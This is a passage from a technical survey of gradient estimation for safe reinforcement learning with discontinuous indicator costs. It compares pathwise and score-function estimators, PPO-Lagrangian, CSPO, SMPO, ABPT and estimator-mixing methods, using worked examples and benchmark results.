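where v is the velocity of the boundary, n is the unit vector pointing out of the unsafe region and dS is a small piece of surface. Dividing by the length of ∇_ε m converts the speed of the margin into the speed of the surface. With a single draw, the surface shrinks to the point ε = −1 and the length of ∇_ε m is σ, so the integral is again −φ(1)/σ.

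Lee and colleagues prove that the full gradient is the pathwise gradient within each smooth region plus such surface integrals over the boundaries. *A unified view of likelihood ratio and reparameterization gradients* (2019) gives an intuition for why both parts are needed. It treats a change in θ as a flow of probability and derives both standard estimators from it. The pathwise gradient adds up the slope of the cost along this flow, so it misses the change in cost where probability flows across a jump. Estimating the surface integrals takes extra work because ordinary samples don't lie on the boundaries.

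Omitting the boundary term matters more when more of the objective is discontinuous. Onoda and colleagues found that this kind of bias played little part on standard robotics tasks, and that controlling the variance of the gradient was enough. Their result does not carry over to an indicator cost, which has no smooth part, so the boundary term is its whole gradient.

### When nothing is random

Without noise, the margin in the example equals θ, so the expected cost is a step function of θ, equal to 1 when θ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its derivative at θ = 0.7 is 0, so the pathwise estimate is now correct, though no more useful. At θ = 0.5 the derivative doesn't exist.

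The same happens over a whole episode if the start state, the policy and the dynamics are all deterministic. The cost is the number of unsafe steps, and it stays constant as θ changes until the margin at some step crosses δ. The objective is therefore a step function of θ. Its derivative is zero between jumps, so a better gradient estimator would not help. An algorithm can still compare the costs at two quite different values of θ, but it is then searching for a jump or measuring the average slope between them rather than the local slope.

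This also explains why the pathwise method still fails when noise is added. Fries points out that a sample average of discontinuous functions is a finite sum of discontinuous functions, and so is not differentiable either. With the 10,000 fixed draws, the average cost falls by 1/10,000 each time a draw crosses the threshold, and near θ = 0.7 these drops are about a tenth of a millimetre apart. Over many drops the average cost falls at a rate of 1.21 per metre, but between drops it is constant. The pathwise method fixes the draws before differentiating, so it measures the slope between drops, which is zero.

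### How noise smooths the step

With Gaussian policy noise, the expected cost at each mean action is a weighted average of the costs of nearby actions. This averaging, known as mollification, turns the step into the smooth curve Φ((δ − θ)/σ). *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that the averaged value obeys the heat equation, with the policy's mean action as position and σ² as time. A threshold cost is like the temperature along a hot bar and a cold bar placed end to end, which at first jumps at the join and then changes more gradually as heat spreads.

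Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) prove in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* that the gradient of the expected return changes at a limited rate for common policy classes, including Gaussian policies with a fixed σ. The reward only needs to be bounded and may jump, so the result covers costs of 0 and 1.

The size of the noise determines where this gradient is large enough to use. The table gives values for the one-step example, first for a policy that aims 0.2 metres outside the threshold and then for one that aims exactly at it:

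| Noise σ | Expected cost at θ = 0.7 | Slope at θ = 0.7 | Slope at θ = δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | −0.39 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.345 | −0.74 | −0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.159 | −1.21 | −1.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | −0.54 | −3.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.00003 | −0.003 | −7.98 |

For a policy at a given distance from the threshold, the slope is steepest when σ equals that distance, here 0.2. The expected cost always falls by a total of 1 as θ moves from far inside the zone to far outside it, so reducing the noise concentrates the same drop in a narrower band. As σ approaches zero, the slope at the threshold grows in proportion to 1/σ, while the slope everywhere else approaches zero.

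A vanishing slope is harmless for a policy that is already safe, but the true gradient is also near zero for some of the policies that most need to change. The curve is symmetric, so a policy with θ = 0.3 has the same slope as one with θ = 0.7. With σ = 0.05, the policy at θ = 0.3 violates the threshold in 99.997% of episodes, yet its gradient is almost zero.

Lakshtanov's test on an option contract follows the same pattern. The contract becomes worthless if a share price falls below 80, and shortening the time to expiry has a similar effect to shrinking σ. With a hundredth of a year left and a share price of 100, the boundary term contributed nothing to the derivative of the contract's value with respect to the share price. At a share price of 80.1, it contributed 2.90 out of 3.24, so the pathwise method alone missed 89% of the derivative.

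Less noise also makes the objective more sharply curved. In the one-step example, the largest second derivative is 0.242/σ², and the general bound that Papini and colleagues derive for Gaussian policies also scales as 1/σ². With an exact gradient, the largest step size they can guarantee will not reduce performance is inversely proportional to this bound, so halving σ cuts that step size to a quarter.

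Too much noise changes the problem that training solves. Keeping the probability of a violation at 5% requires θ = δ + 1.645σ, which is 0.83 metres when σ is 0.2 but 2.14 metres when σ is 1. If an engineer then switches off the noise for deployment, the robot still keeps the larger distance and takes a longer detour than necessary.

Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand at four noise levels, with five random seeds for each. Training succeeded with σ at 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005 and 5. In a second task, balancing a simplified quadrotor, they started from the optimal policy, and its performance collapsed after one round of training. They attribute the collapse to an optimum so narrow that the noise averages it away. However, the standing task used a smooth quadratic penalty, and its objective was rough because the dynamics were chaotic. These experiments support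 the trade-off in σ but don't test it on a threshold cost.

Random starts can also smooth the step. Suppose the policy is deterministic but the robot starts up to 0.3 metres nearer or further away, with every position equally likely. At θ = 0.7 the probability of a violation is then 0.167, and its slope is −1.67. Unlike Gaussian noise, this spread is bounded, so the slope is exactly 0 above θ = 0.8, where every start is safe, and below θ = 0.2, where every start is unsafe. If the robot instead starts from one of ten fixed positions, the expected cost is still a staircase, with steps of 0.1.

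A gradient that exists only because of random starts is also harder to estimate. The pathwise samples are still zero, and the score-function formula from the first section needs the logarithm of an action's probability density, which a deterministic policy doesn't have. Policy noise creates a slope and also provides the density that the score-function estimator needs to estimate it.

### Kinks and jumps

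A function can lack a derivative at a point without causing this problem. The shortfall max(0, δ − m) is zero when the step is safe and otherwise measures how far the margin m falls below the threshold δ. Its slope changes from −1 to 0 at m = δ, but its value doesn't jump. In the one-step example, a pathwise derivative sample is −1 with probability 0.159 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is −0.159, which is exactly the derivative of the expected shortfall.

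Such a kink is harmless because a draw's cost barely changes when the draw crosses the threshold. The jump that multiplies the boundary term is zero, so the pathwise gradient omits nothing. The change in cost divided by h is never larger than 1, and this bound, which a step function lacks, allows the exchange of limits.

An ordinary call option has the same shape as the shortfall. It pays the amount by which a share price exceeds an agreed level, or nothing if the price is lower. *Quasi-Monte Carlo methods for calculating derivatives sensitivities on the GPU* (2022) uses it as the standard example of a payoff that the pathwise method handles correctly. *The computation of Greeks with multilevel Monte Carlo* (2011) gives the general condition that the payoff must be Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness has a limit, and piecewise differentiable. This condition is weaker than Suh and colleagues'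 assumption that the cost is continuously differentiable. The difference matters in robotics because margins often have kinks of their own. For example, the distance to the nearest obstacle has a kink wherever two obstacles are equally close, and training can safely differentiate through it.

*Calculating Variable Annuity Liability 'Greeks' Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (2011) notes that kinks cause errors in second derivatives. The slope of the shortfall is a step function, so its derivative is zero on every sample, even though the second derivative of the expected shortfall is 1.21. This error doesn't affect methods that use only the gradient, but methods that also use curvature would need the boundary term.

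A continuous cost can also be so steep that it behaves like a jump in practice. Suppose the cost falls from 1 to 0 along a straight ramp one centimetre wide, centred on δ. The pathwise gradient is then correct on average, but each sample has about a 1.2% chance of being −100 and is otherwise 0. A batch of 64 samples has a 46% chance of being all zeros. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar ramp, which its simulator uses to model friction, and found that pathwise estimates from finite samples had larger errors than score-function estimates. A narrower ramp is closer to the true threshold cost, but its nonzero samples are rarer and larger.

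## Learning from sampled violations without differentiating the cost

PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a multiplier and kept the Ant within its speeding budget, trains directly on the indicator cost. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) presents an algorithm that becomes PPO-Lagrangian when one of its parameters is zero. The paper's experiments run for 10 million steps, with one update every 20,000 steps.

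### One update of PPO-Lagrangian

The robot first drives for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each under the current policy π_old. At each step the program stores the state, action, reward and cost. Suppose the average episode cost Ĵ_C is 40, against a budget of 25.

This average shows that the policy is unsafe too often, but not which of the 20,000 actions to blame. PPO-Lagrangian therefore fits a cost critic, in this case a network that needs only the state. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it, the critic mirrors the one for reward and predicts the discounted cost still to come:

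$$V_C(s)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k c_{t+k}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Bigr].$$

The program fits the cost-predicting network by ordinary regression, adjusting it until its predictions match the costs that followed each state. These targets are built from zeros and ones, and the regression does not require their derivative with respect to the state.

The next quantity is the cost advantage, which measures how much worse an action turned out than the critic expected. The simplest estimate compares the predictions before and after one step:

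$$\hat A_t=c_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts a future cost of 3 at the robot's position and γ is 0.99. If the robot enters the zone, where the prediction is 6, the advantage is 1 + 5.94 − 3 = 3.94. If it turns away to a position with a prediction of 1, the advantage is −2.01. If it moves closer without entering, to a position with a prediction of 5, the advantage is 1.95, although that step has a cost of 0. The critic's predictions average over many episodes that passed through similar positions, so the algorithm can learn from a near miss, where the indicator is 0. In practice, PPO-Lagrangian uses a weighted average of such advantage estimates over longer stretches of the episode.

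The policy update then makes actions with a high cost advantage less likely. Let ρ_t(θ) be the new probability of the action at step t divided by its probability under π_old. The cost part of the objective is the average over all stored steps of

$$\max\bigl(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),0.8,1.2)\,\hat A_t\bigr).$$

Here "clip" limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once the update has made a harmful action 20% less likely, or a helpful one 20% more likely, the expression is flat, so pushing that action's probability further in the same direction gains nothing. The reward has a matching term. The program adjusts the policy to increase the reward term minus λ times the cost term, going over the batch up to ten times and stopping early if the new policy has moved too far from the old one.

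The multiplier λ changes in proportion to the number of unsafe steps above the limit. With Belouadah et al.'s step size of 0.035, an excess of 15 unsafe steps would raise λ by 0.525.

The jump in the cost doesn't prevent differentiation because θ appears only in the ratio ρ_t. The advantages are stored numbers, so at the start of the update the gradient of the cost term is the average of Â_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t). Belouadah and colleagues explain that the algorithm uses this term as a substitute for the measured episode cost, which can't be differentiated with respect to θ because it depends on the environment's transitions.

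In the one-step example of the previous section, each unsafe draw contributes ε/σ and each safe draw contributes 0, so an unsafe draw of ε = −1.2 contributes −6. In the unsafe draws, the noise carried the robot towards the obstacle, so making them less likely moves the policy's aim away from it. The contributions average −1.21 over all draws, which equals the boundary term that the pathwise gradient omits.

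### Differentiating a learned critic

SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that keeps past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it for many updates. Its cost critic Q_C(s, a) takes the action as well as the state. In the form given by *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), the policy maximizes the average of Q_R − λQ_C over stored states, plus a bonus for keeping its actions random. *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024) describes the update as backpropagation through this objective. The cost part of the gradient is then

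$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{\partial Q_C}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\theta}\Bigr].$$

This is a pathwise gradient through the critic. It does not require differentiating the cost, because the indicator enters only as a number in the critic's training target, c_t + γQ_C(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}).

Part of the critic's slope is also present in the exact Q_C, which averages over later random actions and so smooths their effect, as policy noise smooths a step. But if the simulator is deterministic, the current action alone decides whether the robot lands inside the zone, so the exact Q_C still jumps as a function of that action. A standard network is continuous, so it learns a steep slope in place of the jump. The position and width of that slope depend on the network's architecture and training data.

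In the one-step example, the exact critic is the indicator, so its slope is useless. If a network instead drops from 1 to 0 in a narrow band around the true threshold of 0.5, its average slope is close to the correct −1.21. The average slope is −0.65 if the band is at 0.4 and −1.76 if it is at 0.6. Misplacing the band by 10 centimetres therefore changes the safety gradient by almost half in either direction.

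Critics can also be inaccurate far from the threshold. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a SAC-Lagrangian run in which the cost critic fell to about −800, although true values had to lie between 0 and 100, and the return collapsed. The policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it favors those the critic underestimates, and these underestimates then enter the critic's next targets. A floor of zero on the critic prevented the divergence. The same experiments also needed a very low policy learning rate on the navigation tasks. Raising it from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the return on PointGoal1 to about zero.

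*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) applies the same scheme to robots that see only camera images. The method first compresses recent images and actions into a learned state. Because the costs are 0 or 1, its model of the environment learns the probability that each cost is 1. The critic predicts the expected total cost from the learned state and the action.

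### The gradient of the joint safe probability

Sampling works equally well when the constraint is on the probability of a clean episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe is the first explicit gradient for this case. If the episode starts in a safe state and the action at step t determines the margin at step t + 1, then

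$$\nabla_\theta P(C=0)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_{k=1}^{N}(1-c_k)\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

A product of safe indicators replaces the return. The probability of staying safe from a given state depends on θ through the next action and everything after it. The proof differentiates the first part to get a score-function term, then applies the same argument to the second part from the next state, and repeats this until the episode ends.

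An ordinary policy gradient can ignore rewards that came before an action, since the action had no influence on them. With the product, earlier steps must still be counted, because if the robot was unsafe at step 3, the product is 0 whatever it does at step 500.

The estimate from a single episode is therefore zero unless every step was safe. An untrained policy that violates the threshold in nearly every episode gets almost no safety gradient. To address this, Chen and colleagues later split the product at each action:

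$$\nabla_\theta P(C=0)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\;\prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-c_k)\;P_t\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr],$$

where P_t is the probability, given the current state and action, that all later steps are safe. A critic estimates P_t, and every action before the first violation now contributes. They prove that the weights in this version vary less than in the original, and say openly that this only suggests a less noisy gradient, because the proof leaves out the factor ∇log π.

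In the navigation task with five obstacles, the critic was a smooth curve with two learned parameters, rising from 0 to 1 with the distance to the nearest obstacle. This helps only if the distance depends on the action, for instance if it is measured at the position the action leads to, because a weight that depends only on the state before the action adds nothing to the gradient on average. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, both versions approached the target of 95% clean episodes, but the version with the critic did so faster and varied less between runs. Its multiplier settled near 10, compared with 20 without the critic. In the lunar lander experiment described earlier, the version with the critic was also safer.

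### Safer policies give weaker signals

All these methods need data that contain violations, or at least differences in risk. The table gives the error of the score-function estimate in the one-step example (σ = 0.2, δ = 0.5) as the policy aims further from the obstacle. The last three columns are for batches of 1,000 samples.

| Aim θ | True gradient | Standard deviation per sample | Expected violations | Typical error | Batches with no violation |
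|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.21 | 2.92 | 159 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | 1.79 | 23 | 21% | 0% |
| 1.1 | −0.022 | 0.60 | 1.35 | 86% | 26% |
| 1.3 | −0.0007 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 563% | 97% |

The standard deviation falls as the policy gets safer, but the gradient falls much faster, so the relative error grows. It is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of violations in the batch. At θ = 1.1, about a quarter of batches contain no violation and give a gradient estimate of exactly zero. Reducing the error there to the 8% found at θ = 0.7 would take about 128,000 samples.

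Chen and colleagues' plain estimator weights each sample by 1 − c instead of c, so only clean episodes contribute. At θ = 1.1 nearly every episode is clean, and the large contributions from positive and negative noise have to cancel. The typical error is then about 700%, compared with 86% when the weight is c. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the product brings the error back to 86%, because only episodes with a violation then contribute. No baseline can make up for a lack of violations in the batch.

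This problem is much less apparent with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy that just meets that budget produces around 500 unsafe steps in 20 episodes, which gives a cost critic plenty to learn from. But a policy with a joint safe probability of 95% has on average one unsafe episode in 20, and 36% of 20-episode batches have none. Ray and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limit for standard methods without a replay buffer, because those methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A replay buffer keeps old violations available, but they come from earlier policies and may be far from the states the current policy visits.

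### The original Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues' 2019 benchmark was the first broad test of these methods on indicator costs. They ran PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm that limits each policy update more strictly, and added a multiplier to both. They also ran Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which computes its penalty from scratch at each update. CPO approximates the reward and the cost as linear near the current policy, then solves for the best small step that stays within the budget.

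The table averages the results at the end of training over 18 tasks, with three runs of each. Return and violation are both relative to unconstrained PPO, and violation is the excess over the budget of 25.

| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Both Lagrangian methods removed about 97% or more of the excess, while CPO removed 41%. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that meets it, so CPO's higher return doesn't make up for this. They attributed the result, which contradicted the paper that introduced CPO, to errors in CPO's approximations. Such errors affect the multiplier less because its update uses only the measured count.

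Safety reduced return, however. With the four-legged robot Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalized return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk. Ray and colleagues also cautioned that they had tuned the settings by hand and that the results might not show any algorithm at its best. CPO did better in later results from Belouadah and colleagues. On the newer Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it stayed within the cost limit for the Ant and a simulated humanoid. It exceeded the limit by only about 2 steps on two navigation tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, but by 8 on CarButton.

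### CSPO: scaling the correction by sensitivity

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) compensates for the multiplier's lag with a correction that takes effect as soon as the policy overspends. Let g be the excess over the budget and ∇g its gradient with respect to θ. If g changed along a straight line, the shortest move in θ that removes the excess would have length g/‖∇g‖. CSPO aims to remove a fraction κ of the excess, so it uses the multiplier

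$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\kappa\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\text{a small constant}}.$$

The correction is gentle where the expected cost is steep and a small change in θ has a large effect, and stronger where the cost is flat. The extra term is zero when the policy is within the budget, so CSPO and the original constrained problem have the same solutions. Setting κ to zero gives PPO-Lagrangian.

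With a threshold cost, a pathwise gradient would be zero, and only the small constant in the formula would limit the correction. CSPO instead uses the score-function gradient, which follows the slope of the expected cost. In the one-step example with a budget of 0.05 and κ = 1, the formula gives a move of 9 centimetres at θ = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, where the policy needs 13. But at θ = 0.3 and σ = 0.05, where the policy is almost always unsafe and the expected cost is nearly flat, it gives 355 metres when 28 centimetres would be enough. To guard against such values, CSPO limits the scaling factor to a fixed range and averages it over successive updates. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on accurate cost gradients, which may become noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous.

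They tested it on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25 and five runs per task. The table compares return, with episode cost in brackets, on five of them:

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,056 (19.6) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,639 (28.1) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) |
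| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) |

CSPO stayed within the budget on all nine tasks, and on eight it had the best return of any method that did so. The exception was HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where it returned 2,008, well below the 2,871 of FOCOPS, another first-order method. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since κ was 0.85 for the walking and swimming robots and 0.3 for navigation. A version that set κ automatically was about as safe but didn't consistently earn more reward.

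CSPO's clearest gain over PPO-Lagrangian is that it gets back under budget faster after going over. On average, this took 3.1 rounds on PointGoal, against 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and 5.2 against 14.0 on the Ant. CSPO didn't always have fewer violations, though. It had about as many as PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant and more on PointButton. Scaling by sensitivity seems to explain only part of the faster recovery, because APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty without this scaling, took 4.1 rounds on PointGoal and recovered faster than CSPO on the Ant, the humanoid and HalfCheetah.

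### SMPO: reward weighted by predicted cost

Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), which Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, propose, has no multiplier. It multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the predicted total cost of the episode. Let Ĉ_t be the cost so far plus the cost critic's prediction of what is still to come. With their settings, the weight is almost exactly

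$$f(\hat C_t)=1-3^{\,\hat C_t-d}.$$

The robot's reward is multiplied by a weight that depends on how many unsafe steps it has taken. The weight is 0.96 at three steps below the budget, 0.67 at one step below, 0 at the budget, and −8 at two steps above it. A negative weight penalizes the robot only if its reward is positive. When the robot moves away from its goal, its reward for progress is negative, and a negative weight turns it into a bonus.

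The policy gradient has two terms. The first is the usual score-function term with the weighted reward. The second accounts for how changing the policy changes the predicted cost, and therefore the weight. Zhang and Guo estimate this effect by multiplying the critic's prediction for the next action by the gradient of that action's log-probability. The weight is therefore differentiable, even though the indicator is used only as a number.

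The critic gives distant violations less weight than its discount factor of 0.99 implies. To keep it from overestimating risk, the training objective adds 0.1 times the squared prediction to the squared error. The best prediction is then the target divided by 1.1, and because each target includes the next prediction, the shrinkage compounds. A fully fitted critic would give a violation 20 steps ahead about 11% of its true weight, compared with 82% from discounting alone. A robot that is unsafe on 5% of its steps will reach twice the budget if it continues at that rate, but its reward would hardly change until about halfway through the episode.

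SMPO also starts with a looser budget, lowering it from 50 to 25 over the first 50 rounds (1.5 million steps), so that an inaccurate critic doesn't stop the robot from exploring. The policy is allowed to be less safe during this period, which matters if training takes place on a real robot.

On six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each, SMPO's cost stayed close to the budget, while PPO and CPO clearly exceeded it. SMPO also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all six tasks. On two of the tasks, Zhang and Guo removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the second gradient term, reward grew much more slowly and varied more between runs. With a fixed budget from the start, the robot earned less reward early in training on PointGoal1 and sometimes failed to learn the harder PointGoal2. These changes mainly affected reward, and costs still ended near the budget.

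## Training through a differentiable simulator

The sampling methods in the last section can learn from an indicator cost, but they need millions of simulated steps. If the task is smooth, a differentiable simulator gives a gradient estimate with much lower variance from the same number of episodes. According to Suh and colleagues, the convergence rate of gradient descent depends on this variance. Each pathwise sample takes longer to compute because the program must also run the backward sweep, so training is faster only if it needs sufficiently fewer samples. This is often the case in robot locomotion. Georgiev and colleagues cut each simulated run short where stiff contact forces make the gradient unreliable. Their algorithm earned 40% more reward than sampling methods across several locomotion tasks, including one with 152 action dimensions.

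As the first section showed, an indicator cost contributes nothing to the pathwise gradient, so the policy is trained on the reward alone. The program gives no warning of this, because the reward still produces a gradient of ordinary size, and the printed objective still includes the cost.

### ABPT and the gate that gave no gradient

*ABPT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in drone racing. A quadrotor drone had to fly through four gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Smooth terms in its reward penalized tilt, speed, rotation and distance from the next gate, and a fixed bonus rewarded each passage through a gate. Without the bonus, the drone can score well by hovering next to a gate. But the bonus is an indicator cost with the sign reversed, so backpropagation through time gets no gradient from it.

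They trained policies on four tasks with five random seeds each. Hovering at a point and tracking a circle had fully smooth rewards, while landing and racing included a bonus for success. On the smooth tasks, plain backpropagation did about as well as the best methods, and PPO ended with the lowest reward. Plain backpropagation also worked on landing, because the smooth terms already trained the drone to descend slowly and the bonus only confirmed the touchdown. In racing, it did worst and quickly settled into a poor local optimum. PPO never differentiates the reward, so the bonus did not hinder it.

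Li and colleagues attribute the failure in racing to the missing bonus. The length of the backward pass may also have contributed, since plain backpropagation went back through 512 steps and their own method through only 96. But the short-horizon method of Xu and colleagues also used 96 steps, and it too did much worse than PPO in racing. Its critic predicts rewards beyond the horizon, including later bonuses, so the method recovers only part of the missing gradient.

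Their remedy, Amended Backpropagation Through Time (ABPT), averages two objectives:

$$J=\tfrac12\bigl(J^{N}+J^{0}\bigr),\qquad J^{N}=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^N Q(s_N,a_N),\qquad J^{0}=Q(s_0,a_0).$$

The first objective adds up N steps of simulated reward and uses the critic Q to estimate the rest. The second uses only the critic's prediction at the starting state. Because the critic learns from measured rewards, including bonuses, its gradient can guide the policy toward actions that lead through the gate. The critic has to take the action as an input, because a prediction based only on the starting state would not change with θ.

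In a more controlled test, Li and colleagues blocked the gradient of some reward terms in the hovering task and compared the trained parameters with those from training on the full gradient. Adding the critic's objective brought the two sets of parameters much closer together. ABPT also reached the highest reward on all four tasks, and in racing it learned about as fast as PPO. But it had other advantages over its rivals, since it also rewarded randomness in the policy and started episodes from previously visited states. When Li and colleagues removed each part in turn, dropping the critic's objective hurt performance in landing and racing, the two tasks with a bonus.

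The average restores only some of the missing gradient. The simulator contributes no gradient for a bonus earned within the horizon, so that bonus gets at most half its proper weight, even with a perfect critic. Li and colleagues say performance may degrade if non-differentiable terms make up too much of the reward, and they recommend smooth terms wherever possible. A constraint on unsafe steps is an extreme case, because its cost has no smooth part and can become the largest term in the objective as λ grows.

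A year later, *VisFly-Lab* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks in a more realistic simulator, with air drag, motor lag and a one-step communication delay. ABPT again gained most on the tasks with a bonus. The paper also added a test of ABPT without the N-step objective, the part that differentiates through the simulator. Landing got much worse, but racing hardly changed. This suggests that in racing, where the indicator mattered most, the policy was learning mainly from the critic, much as SAC-Lagrangian does, and the simulator's gradient added little.

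They also tried replacing the gate bonus with a smooth function that rises steeply near the gate. One version passed about as many gates as ABPT but varied much more between runs. It also encouraged the drone to hover near a gate and keep collecting reward, which the original bonus was meant to prevent.

### Steep costs and empirical bias

Most of this work builds on the analysis by Suh and colleagues. Besides the bias at a jump, they describe a problem they call *empirical bias*, which arises when costs are continuous but very steep. In their definition, a gradient sample falls with probability at least 1 − β into a set of outcomes whose average differs from the true gradient by at least Δ, and every sample in that set is within S of that average. When β and S are small, nearly all the samples cluster around a wrong value.

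For example, the gradient samples from the one-centimetre ramp described earlier have a true variance of about 120, but nearly half of all batches of 64 contain only zeros, so their measured variance is 0. As a ramp gets narrower, the true variance of its gradient grows without limit, while most batches have a measured variance of 0. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the bias at a true jump as infinite variance.

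The error can change the policy that training produces, as well as how long training takes. In one of the paper's examples, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The transfer increases as the aim gets closer to the edge of the bar, beyond which the ball misses. The pathwise gradient reflects this increase but not the sudden drop past the edge, so training moves the aim off the bar and can't recover. The score-function gradient accounts for the misses, so the aim settles at a safe distance from the edge. The same problem arises for a robot that earns more reward by driving closer to a forbidden zone.

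### Weighting the two estimators

Instead of choosing one estimator, a program can mix them. With g₁ for the pathwise estimate and g₀ for the score-function estimate,

$$g_\alpha=\alpha g_1+(1-\alpha)g_0,\qquad \alpha_{\text{IVW}}=\frac{v_0}{v_0+v_1},$$

where v₁ and v₀ are their variances. This choice of α is inverse-variance weighting (IVW). If both estimates are correct on average and uncorrelated, it gives the mixture with the lowest variance. In the first section's example with cost a², the variances were 4 for the pathwise estimate and 23 for the score-function estimate with a baseline. IVW puts 85% of the weight on the pathwise estimate and lowers the variance to 3.4.

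The rule depends on variances measured from a batch, which empirical bias makes far too small. Suh and colleagues therefore add a check on accuracy. Their alpha-order batched gradient (AoBG) measures the distance B = ‖g₁ − g₀‖ between the two estimates and uses

$$\alpha=\begin{cases}\alpha_{\text{IVW}} & \text{if }\alpha_{\text{IVW}}B\le\gamma-\varepsilon,\\[2pt](\gamma-\varepsilon)/B & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

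Here γ is the largest error the user will accept (not the discount factor), and ε is a bound on the error of g₀. If the batch is so small that ε exceeds γ, AoBG sets α to 0 and uses only g₀.

In tests, AoBG roughly matched the better of the pathwise and score-function estimators on each task. When one block pushed another, the pathwise gradient did better with soft contact and the score-function gradient did better with stiff contact. In a simulated tennis task, a paddle controlled by 21 parameters had to bounce balls to a target. The pathwise policy missed many balls after training, while AoBG found a successful policy slightly faster than the score-function method.

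Onoda and colleagues reran these experiments and found that AoBG needed a different γ for almost every task, ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, it often fell back on g₀, which is the noisier choice when samples are scarce. They proposed the Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG), which checks whether the sampled costs vary more than the sampled gradients can explain. It uses IVW if

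$$\hat v_1+\varepsilon_v\;\ge\;2(1-c)\,\frac{\hat V[f]}{\sigma^2}-2\lVert\bar g_1\rVert^2$$

and otherwise sets α to 0. In this test, f is the sampled objective, V̂[f] its variance in the batch, ḡ₁ the average pathwise gradient, σ the size of the noise, and ε_v an allowance for error in the measured variance v̂₁. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how far f may depart from a quadratic.

The test comes from the case where f is quadratic. If f has slope b at the mean action and curvature L, its variance is b²σ² + L²σ⁴/2 and the variance of its gradient is L²σ². Substituting these values with c = 0 and ε_v = 0 makes the two sides of the test equal. A jump in f raises its variance but adds nothing to the sampled gradients, so the right side becomes larger and the test fails.

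Onoda and colleagues used c = 0.3 throughout and report that any value from 0.1 to 0.9 solved their optimization tasks about equally well. When a thrown ball could hit a wall, IVW stayed biased near the collision even with 1,000 samples, while AoBG and DDCG both shifted weight to g₀. With 10 samples, DDCG still detected the jump, but AoBG used g₀ almost everywhere. One reason is that AoBG's check relies on the noisy score-function estimate. In a linear test problem with d dimensions, AoBG's check needed about (d + 1)/2 times as many samples as DDCG's to be equally precise. On the tennis task, plain IVW stalled, while AoBG and DDCG finished with similar results, so DDCG's advantage there was that it needed no tuning.

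### When variance matters more than jumps

Onoda and colleagues also asked whether jumps were really what held these methods back on standard robot tasks. Their second method, IVW-H, has no jump detection. It calculates a separate IVW weight for every time step and every component of the action, using the spread across robots simulated in parallel:

$$\alpha_{t,a}=\frac{\hat v_{0,t,a}}{\hat v_{0,t,a}+\hat v_{1,t,a}}.$$

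It mixes the two gradients with respect to the action, then passes the result back through the policy network. Because the parallel robots already supply the samples, the method takes about as long to run as an ordinary pathwise one. By contrast, AoBG and a similar method took so long to train that Li and colleagues left them out of their drone comparison.

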